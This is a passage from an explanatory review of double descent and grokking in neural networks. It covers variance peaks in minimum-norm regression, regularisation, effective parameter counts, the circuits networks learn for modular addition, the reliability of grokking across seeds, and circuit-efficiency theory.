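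*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) analyses linear regression with Gaussian inputs, for which the whole curve can be calculated. Each of the *n* training examples has *p* independent inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. The output is *y* = *x*·*w* + noise, where the noise has variance *s* and the true coefficients *w* have squared norm *r*. Because the inputs are independent with variance one, the expected squared error of a fitted *ŵ* on new inputs is |*ŵ* − *w*|<sup>2</sup> plus the noise variance *s*.

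When *p* is smaller than *n*, there is one best fit. If *X* is the table of training inputs and *e* the noise in the answers, then

*ŵ* = *w* + (*X*<sup>T</sup>*X*)<sup>−1</sup>*X*<sup>T</sup>*e*.

On average the fit is right, so all of the excess error comes from noise. Averaged over training sets, it equals

*s* · *p* / (*n* − *p* − 1), for *p* < *n* − 1.

When *p* is larger than *n*, infinitely many fits are perfect, and gradient descent from zero reaches the one with the smallest norm. The examples span only *n* of the *p* directions in which *w* could point, and the minimum-norm fit is zero in all the others. A random set of *n* directions captures a fraction *n*/*p* of the squared norm of *w* on average, so the fit misses the rest. Adding the error from noise gives

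*s* · *n* / (*p* − *n* − 1) + *r*(1 − *n*/*p*), for *p* > *n* + 1.

With 100 examples and *s* = *r* = 1, the values are:

| Inputs *p* | Error from noise | Error from missed signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.1 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The expected error is infinite between *p* = 99 and *p* = 101. Each row of the table is a separate problem with the same signal norm, so the table does not show how the error changes on a single task as the model grows.

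A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 1.0. The fit with 1,000 inputs does no better, because it has recovered only a tenth of the signal. Its error is far lower than at 110 inputs because its predictions are less extreme, not because it has found a rule. A second descent can therefore happen without any of the learning that part (c) is supposed to explain.

In other settings, the error in the second descent falls below all its earlier values. Suppose that 200 inputs matter equally, there is no noise, and the model uses only *p* of the inputs. The inputs it leaves out then act as noise. With 100 examples and a total squared signal norm of 1, the error is 1.0 at *p* = 0, 1.5 at *p* = 50, 6.1 at *p* = 90, 5.5 at *p* = 110 and 0.5 at *p* = 200. The task stays the same as *p* grows, and each added input supplies signal that the smaller models lacked.

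This improvement is easily lost. With noise of variance 1, the error at 200 inputs is 1.5, which is worse than predicting zero. If the first 20 inputs carry all the signal and the noise variance is 0.1, the error is 0.03 with those 20 inputs and 0.6 with all 200. So the second descent reaches a lower error than a small model when noise is low and the signal is spread over many features that the small model must leave out. It can also do so when a few strong directions in the data carry most of the signal, because a minimum-norm fit then recovers much more than a fraction *n*/*p* of it. Real images are closer to this than to independent inputs, which may be why Belkin and colleagues' largest models did best.

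The example also shows why textbooks missed the peak. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) connects the usual intuitions to a setting where the model predicts fresh answers for the inputs it trained on. In that setting, the example's excess error is *s* · *p*/*n* up to *p* = *n* and then stays at *s*. The peak and second descent appear only on new inputs.

### Why noise raises the peak, and what removes it

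Near the threshold, a model has just enough freedom to fit the data and may need extreme parameters to do so. In a model with one parameter and one training example, if the input is 0.1, an error of 1 in the answer shifts the fitted parameter by 10. If the example also has a second input, with a value of 1 and its own parameter, the same error mostly changes the second parameter in the minimum-norm fit, and the parameters move a total distance of only about 1.

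*Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) proves the general version. The smallest singular value of the table of inputs, σ<sub>min</sub>, measures how much the examples vary in the direction where they vary least. The fit multiplies noise in that direction by 1/σ<sub>min</sub>. Adding a feature cannot raise σ<sub>min</sub> while there are fewer features than examples, and cannot lower it afterwards. σ<sub>min</sub> is therefore smallest when there are as many features as examples, and the variance generally peaks there.

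The error from noise is proportional to *s*, so noisier labels raise the peak. But a peak can occur without wrong labels. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it depends on a mismatch between the data and what the model can express, and that label noise is just a convenient way to create one. In the example with 200 equally useful inputs, the peak appears without noise because the missing inputs create such a mismatch. This would explain the peaks they found on CIFAR-100 and in translation without altering any labels.

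Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, separate these causes on real data, though not with neural networks. They reconstructed maps of sea surface temperature from up to 200 sensors, using a model with 100 typical patterns, and tested 16 combinations of design choices. Without regularisation, the error could spike near 100 sensors, where the number of measurements equals the number of patterns. The spike occurred only when the fit had measurement noise or temperature patterns outside the model to amplify. When they removed both, 100 or more sensors gave a perfect reconstruction.

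Regularisation removed the spike in every combination. In linear regression the usual form is ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ|*w*|<sup>2</sup> to the squared error and works much like weight decay. The penalty changes the factor for each direction from 1/σ to σ/(σ<sup>2</sup> + λ). If σ is 0.01, the factor is 100 without a penalty and about 1 with λ = 0.01. With the penalty, the model no longer fits its training data exactly.

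For the regression in the table above, the best penalty is λ = *p*. With this penalty, the expected excess error for large *n* and *p* is approximately (√(1 + 4γ<sup>2</sup>) − 1) / (2γ), where γ = *p*/*n*. This gives about 0.4 at 50 inputs, 0.6 at 100, 0.8 at 200 and 0.95 at 1,000, with no peak and no second descent. The error rises towards that of predicting zero because each larger *p* is a harder problem with the same amount of data.

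The penalty has to be well chosen. Nakkiran and colleagues also found double descent when they varied the weight decay of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, with weaker weight decay acting like a larger network. Stopping training at the best moment usually removes the peak as well, though the peak survived in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that such precautions make double descent largely irrelevant in practice and may explain why studies of language models of different sizes generally don't find it.

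Averaging several models works for a different reason. Near the threshold, the large errors depend on random details of each training run, so averaging partly cancels them. Nakkiran and colleagues combined the votes of five ResNets, each trained with its own random set of wrong labels, and found that this helped most near the peak.

The linear explanation is less certain for networks that train all their weights. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (Singh, Lucchi and colleagues, 2022) derives a lower bound on a network's test loss after training has converged. The bound is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero curvature of the training loss, which corresponds to the small singular value in the linear explanation, and it diverges at the threshold. The derivation approximates the effect of adding one example, and the bound covers networks with a single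 output. A fall in the lower bound past the threshold also doesn't prove that the test loss falls.

### Are parameters the right thing to count?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), argue that the second descent in the non-deep examples partly reflects how people count parameters. The clearest case is Belkin and colleagues' experiment with decision trees, which sort examples into groups, called leaves, through a series of yes-or-no questions. Belkin and colleagues first gave a single tree more and more leaves until it fitted the training data, then kept the number of leaves fixed and averaged more and more trees. The peak in test error occurs where the horizontal axis changes from leaves to trees. Adding leaves makes a tree more flexible, while averaging trees makes the predictions smoother, so calling both an increase in size is misleading.

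Minimum-norm regression goes through the same kind of change, though less obviously. Up to *p* = *n*, each new feature gives the fit another direction to use. After that, the fit always uses exactly *n* directions, and new features only change which ones.

Curth and colleagues therefore count effective parameters. They write each prediction as a weighted sum of the training answers, then multiply the average sum of squared weights by *n*. A model that averages all the training answers gets 1, and one that copies a single answer gets *n*. In the regression table, the effective count on new examples is about 25 with 20 inputs, 1,111 with 110 inputs and 11 with 1,000 inputs. The errors form a U again when plotted against this count, with an error of 1.0 at 11 effective parameters, 0.25 at 25 and 11.2 at 1,111.

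This objection is weaker for deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues changed only the width of their networks and trained all the weights, so the axis kept the same meaning throughout. They also found double descent over training time, with the number of parameters fixed. Their measure of effective model complexity doesn't depend on counting parameters either, and test error still peaks when this measure is close to *n*.

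*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the effective-parameter measure to neural networks by approximating training as a series of small linear updates. On CIFAR-10, it finds that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions, as measured on unseen images, which would reconcile deep double descent with the classical U-shaped error curve. But researchers can calculate the measure only after training. It describes how the larger network ended up less sensitive to its training labels but does not explain why training had that effect.

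### The account through compression

A recent proposal looks for the source of the peak in the practice of relying on one trained network. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, start from the link between probability and code length that Morris and colleagues also use, by which a right answer with probability *q* takes −log *q* units to record. The average over new examples is the cross-entropy, the usual test loss for classifiers. They prove that its excess over the unavoidable minimum is at most the sum of four quantities:

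- The approximation-and-shift term reflects the mismatch between the true source of the data and the closest source that the network can represent.
- The batch regret is the worst-case loss that even the best predictor suffers because it has to learn from limited data which source it faces.
- The prior cost is the extra worst-case loss from choosing a particular set of starting assumptions about the parameters.
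- The gap between the trained network and the Bayesian average is the cost of using a single network instead of averaging over many, weighted by those assumptions and by how well each network fits the data.

Batch regret can only grow as the set of possible networks grows, so it can't produce a second descent. Cheng and Spiegel suspect that the last of the four quantities causes it. To test this, they trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. They approximated the Bayesian average with eight runs of a noisy form of gradient descent, which keeps moving between plausible networks instead of settling on one. With 20% of the labels randomised, single networks showed the usual peak in test loss, but the average showed no pronounced peak.

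They then randomised all the labels. The best possible prediction is now a probability of one in ten for every class, which all of these networks can represent, so the approximation-and-shift term is zero. Near the threshold, the Bayesian average had a loss of 2.303, which is the natural logarithm of 10 and the loss from guessing evenly. Single networks had an average loss of 8.659, which corresponds to giving the right label a typical probability of about 0.0002, so they were confident in wrong answers.

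Averaging ordinary networks also reduced the peak. With 20% of the labels randomised, averages of 32 or more networks had no peak in classification error. With all labels random, an average of 16 still had a peak, but a smaller one.

There is good evidence that the gap contributes to the peak, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, and Cheng and Spiegel did not measure how tight it is for deep networks. Their Bayesian average is approximate, though longer runs and smaller steps changed its loss by less than 0.02. They also don't explain why the gap shrinks again as networks get wider, which we would need to know to understand the second descent.

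The experiment with random labels still matters for part (c). With no rule to learn, no network could classify new images better than chance, yet the test loss of single networks rose to a peak and then fell. As in the regression example, error can fall past the threshold simply because fitting noise does less damage to a larger model's predictions.

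## Grokking and what the network learns

Grokking gives researchers a more direct way than double descent to test whether a network has found a general rule. They mostly study it on small tasks with an exact rule, where they can examine a trained network's internal workings and check what it computes.

### Filling in the table

Power and colleagues trained networks on tables of mathematical operations. One was division modulo 97, which is division on a clock with 97 hours. On this clock, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, one full turn plus 1. Other tables covered addition, subtraction, polynomials such as *x*<sup>2</sup> + *y*<sup>2</sup>, and the result of applying one rearrangement of five objects and then another. They trained on a random part of each table and held out the rest. The network received every number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after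 4.

For division, Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 entries. It had about 400,000 parameters, not counting the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each symbol). It got nearly all the training entries right in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to approach 100%. The researchers left out weight decay in this run to show how late generalisation can begin. The loss on the held-out half rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell, so this loss can peak during training even when every label is right.

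The delay grows sharply as the training set shrinks. When the training set held 25% to 30% of the table of rearrangements, removing one percentage point of the table's entries raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points makes the network take five to eight times as long to generalise. The time to fit the training entries hardly changed and stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With a large share of the table, accuracy on training and held-out entries rose more or less together. The long delay is therefore typical of training sets only just large enough for the network to generalise.

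On some tables, the network never generalised. For *x*<sup>3</sup> + *xy*<sup>2</sup> + *y* modulo 97, it only memorised, even when it trained on 95% of the entries. The formula is short, so training doesn't always find a short rule when one exists. But these runs lasted 100,000 steps, a tenth as long as the division run, and more training might have helped.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm a network learned for addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon fitted these sums, but got the others right only after about 10,000 epochs.

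The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency *k*. If *p* is the number of hours on the clock, the number *a* has the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, so each step from one number to the next covers *k*/*p* of a full turn. With *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, the calculation runs as follows:

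1. The embeddings represent *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*) for each frequency, and *b* by cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The middle layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. The output layer compares the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer *c* and adds up the results over the frequencies. The score of *c* is, up to a weight for each frequency, Σ<sub>k</sub> cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

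The network outputs the answer with the highest score. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns, and because *p* is prime, this happens only for the right answer.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. At *k* = 1, each number covers about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, or one full turn plus 102.9, which is the angle of 2. With the frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the scores are:

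| Answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998 at *k* = 1, compared with 1 for the right answer. Adding more frequencies widens the margin, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at others. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five of the 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

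### Testing the explanation

The network's weights and activity showed wave patterns at these frequencies, but the patterns might have been a by-product of some other method. Nanda and colleagues therefore used ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the network and measuring the effect.

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing any one of the others did no harm. Keeping only the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so everything else in the scores was slightly harmful noise. In the hidden layer just before the output, ten directions carry the cosines and sines. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. Replacing the activity of 433 of the layer's 512 neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas did not change accuracy.

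These results show that the network needs the five frequencies and hardly anything else. Nanda and colleagues report broadly similar findings for other network depths, primes and fractions of the table used for training.

Because the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could also look for it earlier in training, using two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the key frequencies in the scores, so it falls as the rule improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when they remove the key frequencies, so it stays low as long as the network can answer from memory.

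| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The ordinary losses stayed flat for 8,000 epochs while the rule was forming. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other operations, explains that noise from the memorised answers outweighs the rule's output on new sums until cleanup removes that noise. Test accuracy therefore jumps late, even though the network learns the rule gradually.

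This is the clearest evidence for part (b) of the claim, that a general rule can displace memorised answers. The rise in excluded loss means the network came to depend on the rule even for sums it had once answered from memory. Nanda and colleagues attribute this shift to weight decay, since the rule needs smaller weights than the stored answers. However, their measures cannot forecast grokking, because calculating them requires the key frequencies, which researchers learn from the finished network.

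### Clock and pizza

A network can also learn a different algorithm for addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. The first had ordinary attention, which controls how much each position in the input contributes. In the second, they fixed the attention so that both numbers always contributed equally. They concluded that the first used the algorithm described above, which they call the clock, and the second used another, which they call the pizza.

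The clock has to multiply cosines and sines, and attention makes this possible. The pizza instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 5 and 4 modulo 7, the midpoint lies at 231.4 degrees, halfway between their angles. Doubling that gives 462.9 degrees, the same sum as before. The weakness of this method is that the midpoint of two nearly opposite numbers lies close to the centre of the circle, where its direction is hard to determine. The score therefore has an extra factor:

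Σ<sub>k</sub> |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| · cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*).

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the factor is 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 at the three frequencies. The right answer scores 1.75 instead of 3, but the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.22. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another, so the larger factor there can offset the small one.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing the embeddings to a few circles. With one circle, the network with fixed attention got 32.8% of the sums right, and it failed at particular differences between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the ordinary transformer got 100%. On each single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula accounted for about 75%.

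In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that there are two algorithms. They examined the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues published and found that activity in the first hidden layer after attention formed the same flat disc in both. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. But the two studies measure different things, and a shared disc in one layer doesn't explain why the difference between the numbers affects the final scores much more in one network than in the other.

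Even if the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm, networks don't all compute sums identically. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a network without attention that receives the two numbers side by side forms a torus, the surface of a ring, instead of a disc. The choice of frequencies also varies. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) found that a transformer concentrated 98.5% of the strength of its embeddings in five frequencies, while two plain networks without attention had about 75% in their top five, and these were mostly different frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that all such solutions approximate one scheme, the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several smaller numbers. So whether a task has one general rule or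 several depends on how much detail counts as part of the rule.

Power and colleagues pointed out that a multiplication table without the zeros is an addition table with the symbols renamed. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so you can multiply two of them by adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3<sup>2</sup> and 6 is 3<sup>3</sup>, so 2 × 6 is 3<sup>5</sup>, which is 5. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), transformers use this correspondence to multiply. Earlier analyses of networks trained on multiplication had found a dense jumble of frequencies, but arranging the numbers by their exponents removes the jumble and reveals the addition algorithm.

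### Beyond arithmetic tables

Grokking also occurs on data other than arithmetic, though often only under special conditions. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules by starting training with unusually large weights. They also eliminated it on arithmetic tables. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, repeated their set-up with handwritten digits and film reviews. These results don't show that networks normally grok. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) calls grokking rare and says that suitable training settings can remove the delay in generalisation.

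Researchers have also reported grokking without such special starting weights. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) cites work on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and researchers have looked for similar changes in the pretraining of language models. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found delayed generalisation in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts from the similarity between examples. Linear regression has no circuits of the kind Nanda and colleagues found, so a late rise in test accuracy does not by itself prove that a model has discovered an algorithm.

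A network can also learn a rule without the delay seen in grokking. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all 20 transformers trained on modular multiplication grokked. But training and test accuracy passed 95% at the same time on sparse parity, the task of telling whether the number of 1s in a few relevant positions is odd or even. So part (a) of the claim, that networks able to memorise often reach a general rule, doesn't depend on grokking.

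### How reliably it happens

Most early accounts of grokking rested on a few runs. Manir and Rupa tested more systematically how it depends on the way a network is designed and trained. They trained networks on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, and counted a run as successful if the network got 99% of the other sums right within 400,000 steps. The grokking delay is the number of steps between reaching 99% accuracy on the training sums and reaching it on the others.

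| Network | Weight decay | Successful runs | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, four layers | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Plain, four layers | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| Plain, four layers | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| Plain, four layers | 0.002 | 0 of 3 (did not fit the training sums) | – |
| Transformer | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 |
| Transformer | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
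| Transformer | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

The two kinds of network used different versions of gradient descent, so their weight decay values are not comparable. Each kind kept its memorised answers when its weight decay was too low. Doubling the best value for the plain network stopped it from learning even the training sums.

Three runs are too few to measure the delay well. When Manir and Rupa trained five transformers with a weight decay of 5, the mean delay was 50,800 steps, about twice the figure in the table. Five runs with a weight decay of 1 had the same mean delay. They conclude that transformers take 1.9 times as long to grok as plain networks, but the transformers' delays varied so much that the ratio is uncertain.

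Failures to grok can be equally misleading. Manir and Rupa report that plain four-layer networks did not grok in any of five runs, and attribute this to depth. But all five runs at the same depth succeeded with wider layers, a higher learning rate and lighter weight decay. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a plain network memorised sums modulo 41 within 500 steps but never generalised in 80,000, while a transformer did generalise. The plain network's run may have been too short, since one of Manir and Rupa's two-layer plain networks took 212,000 steps to generalise.

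Under favourable settings, the timing of grokking can be fairly regular. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) ran each of ten configurations with five random seeds, which determine random choices such as the starting weights. The standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8% of the mean, but it reached 18% for a configuration close to the settings where grokking stops happening.

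In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) measured success rates over many more seeds, using a transformer with only 11,856 parameters. On addition modulo 10, the success rate was 20% without weight decay, 27% with weight decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. Success also depended on the amount of data. For *ab* + *cd* modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible inputs, 4 of 10 runs succeeded with 2,000 training examples and all 10 succeeded with 3,000.

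Ootani also varied only the rounding errors. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. Using four processor threads instead of one changes that order. This switched the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, from success to failure or the reverse. One network went from 80% accuracy on held-out sums to zero. The total number of successes hardly changed, from 74 to 81. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor switched 19 of 100 seeds, with 86 successes on one and 85 on the other. The success rate can thus be stable even when the outcome of a single run near the boundary is close to random.

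This study has limits as evidence about grokking. It has a single author, who used AI tools to run and analyse the experiments, and it counts 70% held-out accuracy as success. Training accuracy was also only briefly ahead of held-out accuracy, so the study mostly measures whether networks generalise, not how long they rely on memorised answers first.

A follow-up, *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026), trained networks of the same size from scratch, rather than from a model already trained on text, and for at least ten times as many epochs. At a weight decay of 0.01, 10 of 12 runs succeeded, so many of the earlier runs may have failed because they stopped too soon. All 12 runs succeeded at both 0.1 and 0.3. Ootani concludes that the earlier set-up caused the fall in success at high weight decay, but the follow-up did not test 1.0, the value at which every earlier run had failed.

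Networks can also lose accuracy after they grok. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), test accuracy fell across random seeds when training continued after grokking. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) describes a more abrupt drop after grokking in transformers trained with Muon, a recent alternative to the usual forms of gradient descent. In all five seeds, training and test accuracy both fell below 90% between steps 16,000 and 18,100.

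## Why the general rule overtakes the memorised answers

Nanda and colleagues argue that the general rule replaces the memorised answers during grokking because it uses smaller weights, and weight decay penalises large ones. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a theory and tests its predictions.

### What each solution costs

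The networks in these experiments give every possible answer *k* a score *z*<sub>k</sub>, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The right answer *y* gets the probability

exp(*z*<sub>y</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*z*<sub>k</sub>),

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. It never quite reaches zero. With two possible answers and scores of 2 and 0, the loss is 0.127. Doubling both scores leaves the answer the same but lowers the loss to 0.018. A network that gets every training example right can therefore still lower its loss by raising its scores, usually by enlarging its parameters. Weight decay works against this, because training minimises

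training loss + (α/2) · *P*<sup>2</sup>,

where *P* is the parameter norm and α sets the strength of the weight decay.

Varma and colleagues use "circuit" for any mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into scores. Suppose a network contains one circuit that stores answers and another that computes the rule. Both raise the score of the right answer on the training examples, so the training loss depends only on their combined effect. But one circuit may need a smaller weight norm than the other to produce the same effect, which makes it more efficient. If the rule circuit is more efficient, training can reduce the sum of the training loss and the norm penalty by strengthening that circuit and weakening the stored answers, even when the training loss is almost zero.

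Efficiency explains why the general rule overtakes the memorised answers, but not why this happens late in training. The theory therefore has three conditions: a memorising circuit and a general circuit both fit the data, the general one is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. Varma and colleagues leave open why the general circuit is slower to learn.

To check that these conditions are enough, they simulated the two circuits as lookup tables. One table gave right answers everywhere, and the other gave right answers on the training examples and confident wrong answers elsewhere. Gradient descent adjusted only their strengths, *w*<sub>gen</sub> and *w*<sub>mem</sub>. A table at strength *w* had a norm of *P* · *w*<sup>1/κ</sup>, where κ was 1.2 and the basic cost *P* was 1 for the rule and 2 for the memorised answers. For a given total strength, the weight decay penalty is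 then smallest when

*w*<sub>gen</sub> / *w*<sub>mem</sub> = (*P*<sub>mem</sub> / *P*<sub>gen</sub>)<sup>2κ/(2−κ)</sup>,

which is 2<sup>3</sup>, or 8. Weight decay thus moves most of the strength to the rule but leaves some memorisation in place. If κ were above 2, the cheapest split would put everything on the rule.

When the rule also had a slow start, it didn't grow noticeably until about step 2,500, and the test loss fell long after the training loss. When the rule's basic cost was 4 instead of 1, the test loss never fell. When both tables could grow equally fast, the two losses fell together. The simulation has the three conditions built in, so it can't show that real networks meet them.

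### The critical dataset size

In a network trained with weight decay, a general rule can fit a large enough training set with a smaller weight norm than memorised answers can. When an example is added to the training set, the network can keep the same norm if it already gets that example right, but it needs some extra norm to correct a wrong answer. A memorising circuit gets nearly every new example wrong, so it needs more norm as the training set grows, while a general rule gets new examples right and needs the same norm however many are added.

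With very few examples, memorising should be cheaper. As the training set grows, its cost rises until it equals that of the rule. This is the critical dataset size, *D*<sub>crit</sub>, the number of examples at which

*P*<sub>mem</sub>(*D*<sub>crit</sub>) = *P*<sub>gen</sub>

for the same scores. For illustration, suppose that the rule needs a squared norm of 500 and each stored example adds 0.5. Storing 200 examples costs 100, much less than the rule, while storing 5,000 costs 2,500. The two are equal at 1,000 examples. The argument doesn't need the cost to rise in a straight line like this, only to rise. But if a task has few possible inputs, even the complete table may be too small for the rule to become cheaper.

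The strength of the weight decay, α, doesn't appear in the equation. Doubling α doubles the penalty on both circuits, so it doesn't change which one has the smaller penalty. It may still change how long the network takes to switch.

### Four tests on addition

Varma and colleagues tested the theory with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, where the full table has 12,769 sums.

Varma and colleagues first measured the norm needed to memorise and the norm needed to use the rule. They trained some networks on random labels, so that they could only memorise. They trained others on large parts of the table to get networks that used only the rule, and checked that more than 95% of the strength of the scores came from the wave patterns of the addition algorithm. They then compared networks with similar scores for the right answer. Memorising took a larger norm as the training set grew,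 while the norm for the rule stayed the same. But the norm varied widely between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than the rule did. Varma and colleagues suspect that some choices of frequencies make the rule more efficient than others.

Varma and colleagues next tested whether grokking could be reversed. They trained networks on the whole table until every answer was right, then continued training on a small part of it. If that part is below the critical size, memorising is more efficient than using the rule, and the network should lose the rule. They observed this effect, which they call ungrokking. Accuracy on the remaining training sums stayed at 100%, while accuracy on the omitted sums fell to almost zero for the smallest training sets. The change with training set size was sharp, with accuracies on the omitted sums of about 70% at 800 to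 1,000 training sums. Networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, but here the researchers had only removed examples. They also found ungrokking on other modular arithmetic tasks and on tables of rearrangements.

Repeating the experiment with different strengths of weight decay barely changed the curve of final accuracy against dataset size. This is hard to explain if weight decay works by erasing memorised answers, because stronger weight decay should then protect the rule. The theory that weight decay only favours whichever circuit needs smaller weights to produce the same output does predict this result.

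Close to the critical size, neither circuit has much of an advantage, so a network might end up with a mixture, though the theory doesn't require this. To look for such cases, Varma and colleagues trained networks from 10 random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed what they call semi-grokking, a late rise to a middling test accuracy, such as 83%. Many other runs stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. One run with 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its parameter norm then dropped suddenly and its test accuracy rose to 100%, possibly because it had learned a more efficient version of the rule. Some of the six might also have reached full accuracy with longer training.

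The experiments also exposed a weakness in the idea of a single critical size. Networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 sums ended with a test accuracy of about 70%, but networks that already had the rule fell to that level only when the training set was cut to 800 to 1,000 sums. If the outcome depended only on which circuit was more efficient, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an oversimplification, since the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns. In the ungrokking experiments, networks that started with the rule also reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so training from scratch evidently does not always find the most efficient solution.

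### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection is that networks can grok without any weight decay, as Power and colleagues' transformer did on division. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, but reply that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this effect. Weaker weight decay would then slow the switch to the rule but not prevent it, which is roughly what researchers observe.

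Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, offer a different reason why weight decay is so often necessary. Once a network gets all its training examples right, it can keep lowering the loss by multiplying all its scores by the same factor, without changing its answers. They found that training steps then increasingly scaled up the scores in this way, especially in the output layer. The scores grow until ordinary computer arithmetic can no longer add up the terms of the softmax accurately.

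In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than 2<sup>−23</sup> (about 0.0000001) to 1 leaves exactly 1. With two possible answers, if the right one's score is 17 higher, its term in the softmax is about 24 million times as large as the other. The computer rounds the sum of the two terms to the larger one, so the probability of the right answer is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. Training on that example then no longer raises the right answer's score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

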